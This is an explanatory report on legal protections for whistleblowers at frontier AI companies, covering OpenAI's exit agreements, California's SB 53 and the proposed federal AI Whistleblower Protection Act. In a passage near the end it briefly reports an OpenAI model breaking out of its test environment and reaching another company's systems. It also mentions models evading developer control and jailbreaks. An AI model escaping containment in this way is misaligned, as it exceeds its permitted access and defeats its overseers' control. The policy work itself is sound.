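# Researchers designing whistleblower protections for AI lab employees

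## Who works on protecting AI whistleblowers, and what problem are they trying to solve?

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to a manager, an authority or the public. Since 2024 a small group of lawyers and policy analysts has worked on protecting whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, the few developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them) that build the most capable AI systems. Some draft and criticise bills, while others press companies to change their contracts or help worried employees find lawyers. They all start from the observation that the people who build and test a new model often learn of its dangers before anyone outside does, but can lose their job, a large block of shares and sometimes the right to stay in the country if they speak up.

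### What an anti-retaliation law does

Most whistleblower law is anti-retaliation law. It forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish a worker for a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the statute's conditions on who may report, what they may report, and to whom. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research institute, describes the standard case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer then fires her, she can sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or her job back. Protection is less certain if the worker is a contractor, if the danger breaks no law, or if the report goes to a journalist instead of a regulator.

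The United States has no general federal whistleblower statute for private-sector workers. Congress has instead passed protections for one industry or subject at a time. The Federal Railroad Safety Act covers railroad workers, and the Food Safety Modernization Act covers food workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees generally, but only when they file complaints under that act. State laws fill some of the gaps. California's matters most here because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, and its general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or inside the company. Judges in many states have also created a rule that employers cannot fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy". This rule often protects whistleblowers, but it depends so much on the court and the facts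 that even a good lawyer may struggle to tell a client in advance whether she is protected.

Two other bodies of law, contract law and trade secret law, discourage employees from disclosing what they know. Technology companies routinely ask staff to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information, and some add a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. American courts generally enforce signed agreements. They sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee has to risk a lawsuit to find out whether they will. Under trade secret law, a person who leaks valuable technical information can be sued or prosecuted. Since 2016 a federal act has granted immunity to those who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate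 a suspected violation of law. LawAI does not want to abolish trade secret protection. If the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one of its engineers.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) of LawAI illustrate the resulting gap with a hypothetical in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company's testers find that a new model, if its safeguards are slightly manipulated, will plan and execute cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might be able to convict the company after a disaster, but before one, nobody can be sure that it has broken the law, so an employee who quietly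 takes the results to a government agency can't be sure of protection. California has since narrowed this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

The case for relying on insiders rests partly on evidence from other industries. Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers under a programme that dates from 2012. Ganz and Koch (2026), citing a law review article, report in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. People in those fields know roughly what a violation looks like, so these figures support the AI case only by analogy. Perhaps the better argument is that when Bullock and Arnold wrote, the United States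 had few mandatory audits or reporting duties, so lab staff were often the only people who both had the test results and could understand them.

### The OpenAI exit contracts

The field took its present shape from one episode in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast where AI was heading, and he resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence in the company's approach to safety. On 11 May, he confirmed in a comment on the online forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* values the equity at approximately $2 million; Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news outlet, gave about $1.7 million. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he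 had accepted on joining still bound him.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Departing employees who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a breach, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, shares they had already earned. Departing staff had apparently faced this choice since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders had not heard about the terms.

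OpenAI backed down within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known the provision was in the paperwork. AIWI notes that Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the language from future exit papers and to release former staff from non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported an exception for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It is hard to establish how fully OpenAI kept its promise to release former staff. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them and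 cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed, but others may have been released and chosen not to say so.

The company's reversal did not change the law. As Bullock and Arnold observe, any other developer could still offer its staff the same contract. Such a contract puts more pressure on employees who are paid partly in equity, because an employer who can threaten that equity has far more leverage than one who can threaten only the next month's salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median total pay of around $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity.

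### The "Right to Warn" letter

After the Vox story, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo his services for free. Kokotajlo accepted and referred others to him. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees, five of them named (Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) and two anonymous. Four were current OpenAI employees, all anonymous. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the text.

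The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public so long as they protect trade secrets;
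4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but they wanted to remain free to go public until then.

They had a legal reason for appealing to companies instead of relying only on the courts. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", they wrote, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. That was largely right for someone working in California in 2024, but it goes a little too far as a statement about American law in general. Illinois protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, even where no law has been broken, and federal civil servants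 have a similar protection, as LawAI notes. Much of the later drafting work extends that standard to AI companies.

The letter names no lawyer, but AIWI records that Lessig represented the group pro bono. In the podcast episode *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*, Frazier, Lessig and Patja (2024) discuss his work for some of the signatories. About a week after the letter came out, he told Gazetteer SF that he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, more than the seven who had signed it. He also thought the equity threat was legally weak, because California treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to extract a new promise.

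### The complaint to the SEC

In a parallel legal effort, a different lawyer, Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center and the Washington law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, filed a complaint with the SEC for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* dates the filing to June. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, adds that a letter to the SEC's chairman followed on 1 July, nearly four weeks after the open letter. Some accounts, including LawAI's guide, attribute the open letter and the complaint to the same people. They may be right, but Kohn has kept his clients' identities confidential.

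Kohn asked for no new rights. He argued that OpenAI's contracts already broke securities law, which bars companies from obstructing reports to the SEC. The firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
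- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- confidentiality terms covering agreements that themselves contained violations;
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Kohn wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it inform current and former staff of their rights. The SEC has announced no action. Even if it had granted every request, employees would have gained a channel for reporting securities violations but no right to warn about a dangerous model.

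The complaint had more effect in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, obtained the complaint letter. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, citing the complaint and the June open letter, and asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), which most of the people below have since worked on.

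### Those who draft and criticise law

Two lawyers, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, do most of this work at LawAI. Bullock, the Senior Policy Director according to LawAI's *Charlie Bullock* page, advises state and federal policymakers and studies whistleblower bills and when federal law overrides state AI law. Arnold, the Managing Director of US Law & Policy according to LawAI's *Mackenzie Arnold* page, is a former federal appeals court clerk who works on administrative law and liability. Their main contribution is to argue that the law should protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, and should ban contracts that waive this protection. They present this as a light measure because a company can comply simply by not retaliating.

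The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) is a think tank whose work extends well beyond whistleblowing and mostly concerns assessing and managing risk. Richard Mallah founded and leads it, and he also works part-time at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, according to CARMA's *Our Team*. CARMA is a project hosted by another organisation, SEE, according to its *Join Our Team*. Abra Ganz, who trained in classics and logic and came to policy through technical AI research, has been central to CARMA's whistleblower work. By July 2026 she had become Head of AI Policy at Pour Demain while remaining affiliated with CARMA. She has co-written a general guide to drafting AI whistleblower law and a set of amendments to the AIWPA, and she advised the European Union's AI Office on its reporting channel.

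Two younger lawyers wrote the amendments with her and Karl Koch of AIWI. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), Raqda Sayidali is a Legal Research Fellow at CARMA and a Research Scholar at the ILINA Program, and Mark Gitau did the work as a CARMA fellow and was due to begin a Master of Laws at Harvard in the autumn of 2026. At CARMA, Sayidali maps reporting channels and protections across the US, the UK and the EU. Gitau previously researched model evaluations, and the amendments would extend the AIWPA to outside evaluators, who may see a developer's failures without ever having been its employees.

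### Those who advise insiders

Koch, a former management consultant who sold a software business in 2023, founded AIWI in early 2024 with Maximilian Nebl. It was called OAISIS until 2025. Koch runs the organisation, and Nebl builds its technology and handles security, which matters because AIWI takes questions from anonymous sources. AIWI helps insiders reach technical experts, lawyers and funds, and Koch also works on legislation. Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a long-established German support organisation, hosts AIWI, and its managing director, Kosmas Zittel, sits on the AIWI team as a partner. AIWI does not name a funder in its description of itself.

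AIWI is also separate from Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology and whose co-founders include the lawyer Jennifer Gibson. The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a joint report supporting Grassley's bill, lists AIWI, Psst.org and CARMA as separate contributors.

Established whistleblower lawyers and organisations bring experience from other industries. Kohn's firm has fought restrictive NDAs since 1988 and brought the first successful SEC case against one in 2015, and Kohn has used that experience to test how far existing law already reaches. The Government Accountability Project, a long-established American whistleblower organisation, and the National Whistleblower Center have both endorsed the AIWPA. The people and groups working on these protections overlap a good deal. Kokotajlo and Russell both back an AIWI campaign for companies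 to publish their whistleblowing policies, and AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* thanks Saunders, another signatory of the letter, for his help.

### Those who study past cases

Fewer people study what happened to earlier whistleblowers. AIWI publishes case studies, the fullest of which reconstructs the Kokotajlo affair, though AIWI also campaigns on the issue and counts Kokotajlo as a supporter. Its joint report with Psst and CARMA includes a study of aviation, which has a longer history of safety reporting. Among academics, Sophie Luskin has moved to Princeton from Kohn's firm, where she was the press contact for the SEC complaint. Jason Green-Lowe and two co-authors published "Silicon sentinels" in the *Liberty University Law Review* in 2025, and Ganz and Koch draw on it for their claim that insiders can spot AI risks far better than a regulator.

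## What do the laws already in force protect?

For most people at frontier AI companies, the main protection is California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code § 1102.5. LawAI calls it the most important existing law for AI whistleblowers. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. Within the company, she can report to a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Her employer may not adopt a policy that prevents her from reporting.

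Section 1102.5 does not protect people who report a danger that involves no violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), would give extremely effective help to someone making bioweapons. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no rule by doing so, the statute does not protect a tester who alerts the government. It also leaves out contractors. Koch and Ganz point out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a June 2026 guest commentary for LawAI, that AI companies often hire them to probe models for flaws and run safety evaluations.

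Trade secret law has a similar gap. Test results on an unreleased model may well be trade secrets, and the immunity in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers only confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking. A tester who sends evidence of fraud to an official is therefore immune, but she may not be if the evidence concerns a release that is dangerous but lawful. She has no immunity under the act if she goes to a journalist. The immunity covers only liability for disclosing the secret, so it does not stop the company from firing her.

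### What SB 53 added

SB 53 fills part of this gap. It creates new legal duties, and therefore new violations that staff can report. It also protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken the law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because these are now legal requirements, § 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a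 breach of them. The Institute for Law & AI commentary calls this the law's major success, since employees can now report a company's false safety claims, though only to the authorities. In January 2026 Koch and Ganz could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large.

The protection for reporting a danger is narrower. It belongs to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also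 do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester in the bioweapons example would now have a good claim, provided that such risks are part of her job. LawAI also imagined a case in which the model gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks, while the company hides the results and publicly misstates them. LawAI was writing about an earlier draft, but an employee who reported this would probably be unprotected under the enacted law too, no matter how many people might die. Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons, and a person, not the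 model, commits the attack. The false statement may also be lawful under SB 53, because the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the company's framework for managing it.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. It does not protect disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI commentary and Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) both observe that "federal authority" does not clearly include members of Congress.

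Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporting employee every month and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This partly provides the anonymous route to the board that the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause, a stricter test, to claim protection from retaliation under SB 53. If the company works out who she is, which may be easy when few people have access to the channel, she could have used it properly and still have no claim under the act.

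An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in her dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company not to retaliate while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

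### How the bill became narrower

An early draft of SB 53, from the first half of 2025, covered more people than the final law. It protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, which LawAI thought close to ideal. But the final law is more generous on the threshold, which the draft set at 100 or more deaths, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*.

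Bullock and Arnold tried to influence the policy behind SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened a working group of AI experts after vetoing SB 1047, a more demanding bill, in 2024. The group's draft report seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only where the conduct violated company policy. In their comments of 8 April, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected that this rule would punish companies for adopting strict policies, since a company with no policy could not violate one. They recommended the federal civil service standard, a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and a secure government office or hotline to receive reports. SB 53 uses almost the same words for the danger but ties them to its definition of catastrophic risk, which makes its protection much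 narrower than Bullock and Arnold wanted.

Most of the narrowing came in the first days of September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made since its previous hearing "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits that were to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, investigated the amendments in December 2025 but could not establish who had asked for each one. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the outlet he could not recall the details.

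One change, however, broadened the protections. LawAI had warned that the draft's ban on any "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing probably would not cover an NDA negotiated with one employee. The enacted text adds "contract" to that list. This matters a good deal after the OpenAI exit agreements, although it helps only covered employees.

### The verdicts on SB 53

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* (November 2025), Ganz and Koch welcomed the law but thought it put the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. They explain that companies must submit summaries of their risk assessments but need not report the specifics of a catastrophic risk until harm has occurred. Reporting those specifics earlier is left to individual employees, who may lose their careers over it. Outside evaluators are well placed to share the burden because they do not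 work for the company, but the amendments left them unprotected, and an NDA can silence them.

Koch and Ganz hoped that the state would make up for this by requiring more detailed assessments from companies. That seems optimistic, because the act tells the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way to receive summaries but does not clearly let it dictate what they contain. By June 2026 Koch and Ganz were warning that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act where no one has broken the law. A whistleblower could therefore be well protected and still be reporting to an official who can do little with the information.

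Their other main worry is that employees can't be sure what the law protects. "Covered employee" might mean only a few people on a safety team, or it might include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can count as a critical safety incident. Nobody will know which until a court decides. An employee also has to guess how large a disaster that has not happened would be, and whether the deaths would come from one incident or several.

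SB 53 can protect a covered employee who warns of a risk before it causes harm. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the law mostly protects warnings made after harm has occurred, and its comparison with other industries marks earlier warnings as "not protected", but this seems to confuse two definitions. Most critical safety incidents do require harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered and what companies must report, not what a covered employee can warn about. One advocate told the outlet that she must prove that more than 50 people would be killed or injured, but she only needs reasonable cause to believe it. The outlet's comparison of who is covered is stronger, because federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors, and they cover safety hazards well below SB 53's threshold.

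External reports also have somewhat stronger confidentiality protections than critics suggest. Koch and Ganz write that the external channels don't require anonymity or confidentiality, but SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the law behind that hotline requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public records requests. It is less clear what happens to the caller's name after the initial review.

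The remedies are more open to question. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or damages and still allows employers to require arbitration, which keeps disputes out of open court. Koch and Ganz think a whistleblower could recover damages through a retaliation suit, and the act does preserve remedies available under other state laws. They are more concerned about the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

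The main defence of SB 53's narrow scope comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the law. He told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. He also wanted to respect companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. Koch and Ganz concede that safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports. But protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to leave out contractors, because SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company. Adding contractors would not have given anyone a right to publish secrets or pass them to a rival.

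Before the law passed, *More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argued that even the narrow version was too easy to abuse. An employee who expected to be laid off could file a weak claim, get a quick court order and keep her job for months while the company felt pressure to settle. Quarterly briefings to directors would also create a paper trail that lawyers could use in unrelated suits against the company. The newsletter proposed requiring early evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, and making people who file meritless claims pay costs. Weak claims are a real risk because the standard for a temporary order is low. But California already offered similar orders to employees who report ordinary violations of law, so SB 53 extended an existing remedy to a small group. Companies can also still dismiss people for unrelated conduct.

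There is no public count yet of how often employees have used the law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states protect warnings of danger without a catastrophe threshold. In one of them, New York, § 740 of the Labor Law, as published by the New York State Senate, bars employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses a practice that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She need not show that the practice breaks a law. The law also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to the text in Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022). However, an employee must generally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body, according to a copy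 of the law posted by Stony Brook University. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 let employees go straight to the authorities.

Illinois law uses the same standard of danger but requires only a good-faith belief, and it also covers dangers to employees, as Bullock and Arnold told the California working group. The tester in the explosives example would have a much stronger case in either state than in California. But she can't simply choose the more protective law. Koch and Ganz note that California's whistleblower rules govern employment contracts under California law, and most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

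New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version had a whistleblower section with retaliation penalties of up to $10,000 per violation per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final act relies on § 740 instead. Workers arguably lose little from this change, because § 740 is broader than California's AI-specific protection, and the RAISE Act's disclosure and incident-reporting duties will give them more violations to report.

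In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's portal, where they can remain anonymous, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). She did not name any company. In November she set up a unit to protect residents from potential harms of AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). These steps give workers a known place to report and perhaps someone able to understand what they send, but they don't change anyone's legal rights.

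### Europe

The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025 after taking advice from Ganz. Since August 2026, people who report breaches of the AI Act can also claim protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Unlike SB 53, the directive also covers their family members. According to the Institute for Law & AI commentary, this is important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. In the United Kingdom, proposals on NDAs from November 2026 have not yet become law.

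Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if no American agency had the expertise to handle them. That would be legally risky for someone employed in California, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to foreign regulators, and the federal trade secret immunity covers only disclosures to lawyers and to federal, state and local officials.

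## What would the bills in Congress add, and how do the researchers want them changed?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA) would protect AI workers throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House.

### What the AIWPA would protect

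The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect two kinds of report. The first is about an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. The second is about an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In both cases, the worker needs only a reasonable belief. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it applies to small companies as well as frontier developers.

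The bill covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. They can report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they can go to a supervisor or to a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or stop the problem. The bill does not protect people who go to a journalist or an outside safety organisation.

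A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill takes its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. As under SB 53, she would have to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, and the employer would then have to prove that it would have done the same without the report.

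A whistleblower who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and the employer can't force her into arbitration before she seeks relief. The bill doesn't offer cash awards like those the SEC pays.

### The cyberattack case under three laws

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case shows how much the AIWPA would add. In it, a company releases a model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks, although its own staff distrust the safeguards, and misstates the test results. Suppose an evaluator confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her.

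| | California's § 1102.5 | SB 53's protection for danger | AIWPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must reasonably believe | The company broke a law | The danger comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Would it cover her as a contractor? | No | No | Yes |
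| Her likely position | Uncertain | Weak, unless the attack could injure many people | Good |

Her best argument under § 1102.5 is that reporting the misstatement would be reporting a violation of SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the attacks would cost tens of millions of dollars, far below SB 53's threshold, so the company could reply that the risk it misdescribed was not catastrophic. She would then have to argue that crippling critical infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

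She would need the same argument under SB 53's protection for reports of danger. That protection also applies only if the model carries out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. If a hacker jailbreaks the model and then directs it, the company could say a human was in charge.

The AIWPA avoids both problems. The danger is specific because her test results show what the model can do, and the bill sets no $1 billion threshold. The company could still argue that its new safeguards were an appropriate response, though her colleagues' low opinion of them would help her. Bullock and Arnold built the case to expose the gap that the AIWPA fills, so the bill was likely to do well on it.

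Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

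### LawAI's design choices

In its design guide, LawAI identifies three main choices for legislators: whether to set up a reporting process, how broad the protection should be, and whether to stop contracts from overriding that protection.

LawAI wants a hotline or a designated office that can handle sensitive technical information. Workers would know where to report, and companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets. LawAI also recommends that the law protect disclosures that meet the "substantial and specific danger" standard, and that it cover contractors and unpaid outside testers as well as employees. Finally, it recommends making any contractual waiver of whistleblower rights unenforceable, as federal securities law already does.

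Bullock and Arnold concluded in 2025 that the AIWPA meets almost all of these recommendations. They emphasize the protection for reports of danger most, because the law tends to lag behind new technology. Their example is Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999 whose legality was unclear at first. By the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology. Lower courts held some of these services lawful until the Supreme Court reversed those decisions in 2005. An AI worker could face a similar delay while a dangerous model is already in use.

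The bill falls short of the guide in two ways. It creates no hotline or office, and it leaves out testers whom the developer does not pay.

It also leaves a problem with trade secrets. The AIWPA protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. If the evaluator's test results are trade secrets and the release broke no law, the company might argue that she acted unlawfully by handing them over. In their best-practice guide, Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, which would solve this, but the detailed amendments they and two colleagues proposed for the AIWPA do not include it.

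### What AIWI and CARMA would change

Gitau and colleagues published those amendments in July 2026 for AIWI and CARMA. They want Congress to pass the AIWPA, ideally in a stronger form.

They first propose deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that the bill protects any report of a substantial and specific danger. Federal civil servants already have this protection, and courts have interpreted it for three decades. According to Gitau and colleagues, no other federal whistleblower law has the extra words. They fear that a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate, while an employer could defend itself by pointing to any token measure. This may overstate her burden a little, since she needs only a reasonable belief on each point. But the words may also leave someone who has just discovered a danger unprotected when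 she first reports it, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

The researchers also want the AIWPA to cover breaches of state AI laws. As drafted, it would not protect a researcher for reporting that her company had violated California's safety framework rules, unless the violation also broke federal law or involved a substantial danger. An employee in California could still use § 1102.5, so the change would most help contractors and people in states with weaker laws. A related amendment would protect workers who help someone else make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

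The amendments would also help outside evaluators, who often test a model under an unpaid partnership between their own organisation and the developer. They may discover that the developer has published only the favourable results, or has set up a test in a way that understates what the model can do. The AIWPA would not protect them against the developer, because the developer does not employ them. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a developer can punish them by cutting off their access or suing them. The amendments would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.

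Gitau and colleagues support this with the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report shareholder fraud. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Grassley, who had helped write the provision, was among those who objected. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers contractors' employees.

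#### Money, visas and proof

The AIWPA would make a company compensate the whistleblower but would not fine the company. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be up to $50 million, compared with SB 53's maximum fine of $10,000 for retaliation. The researchers would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. They expect few prosecutions but think personal liability would deter managers in a way that company payouts do not.

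Double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds, because much of a frontier lab employee's pay is in equity and courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares that she loses. Gitau and colleagues note that in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not "wages", which casts some doubt on Lawrence Lessig's argument about OpenAI's exit contracts. Their amendment would explicitly include equity in back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would go further and list taking back equity as a form of retaliation. They add that shares in private companies are hard to sell except in sales the company controls, which gives the company leverage even over employees who fully own their shares.

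For workers on visas such as the H-1B, losing a job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. The amendments would treat withdrawing visa sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case that this had put her status at risk would get permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. Gitau and colleagues call the POWER Act a direct precedent, but it is also only a proposal. The visa amendment may be the hardest to pass, since it would add an immigration question to an employment bill.

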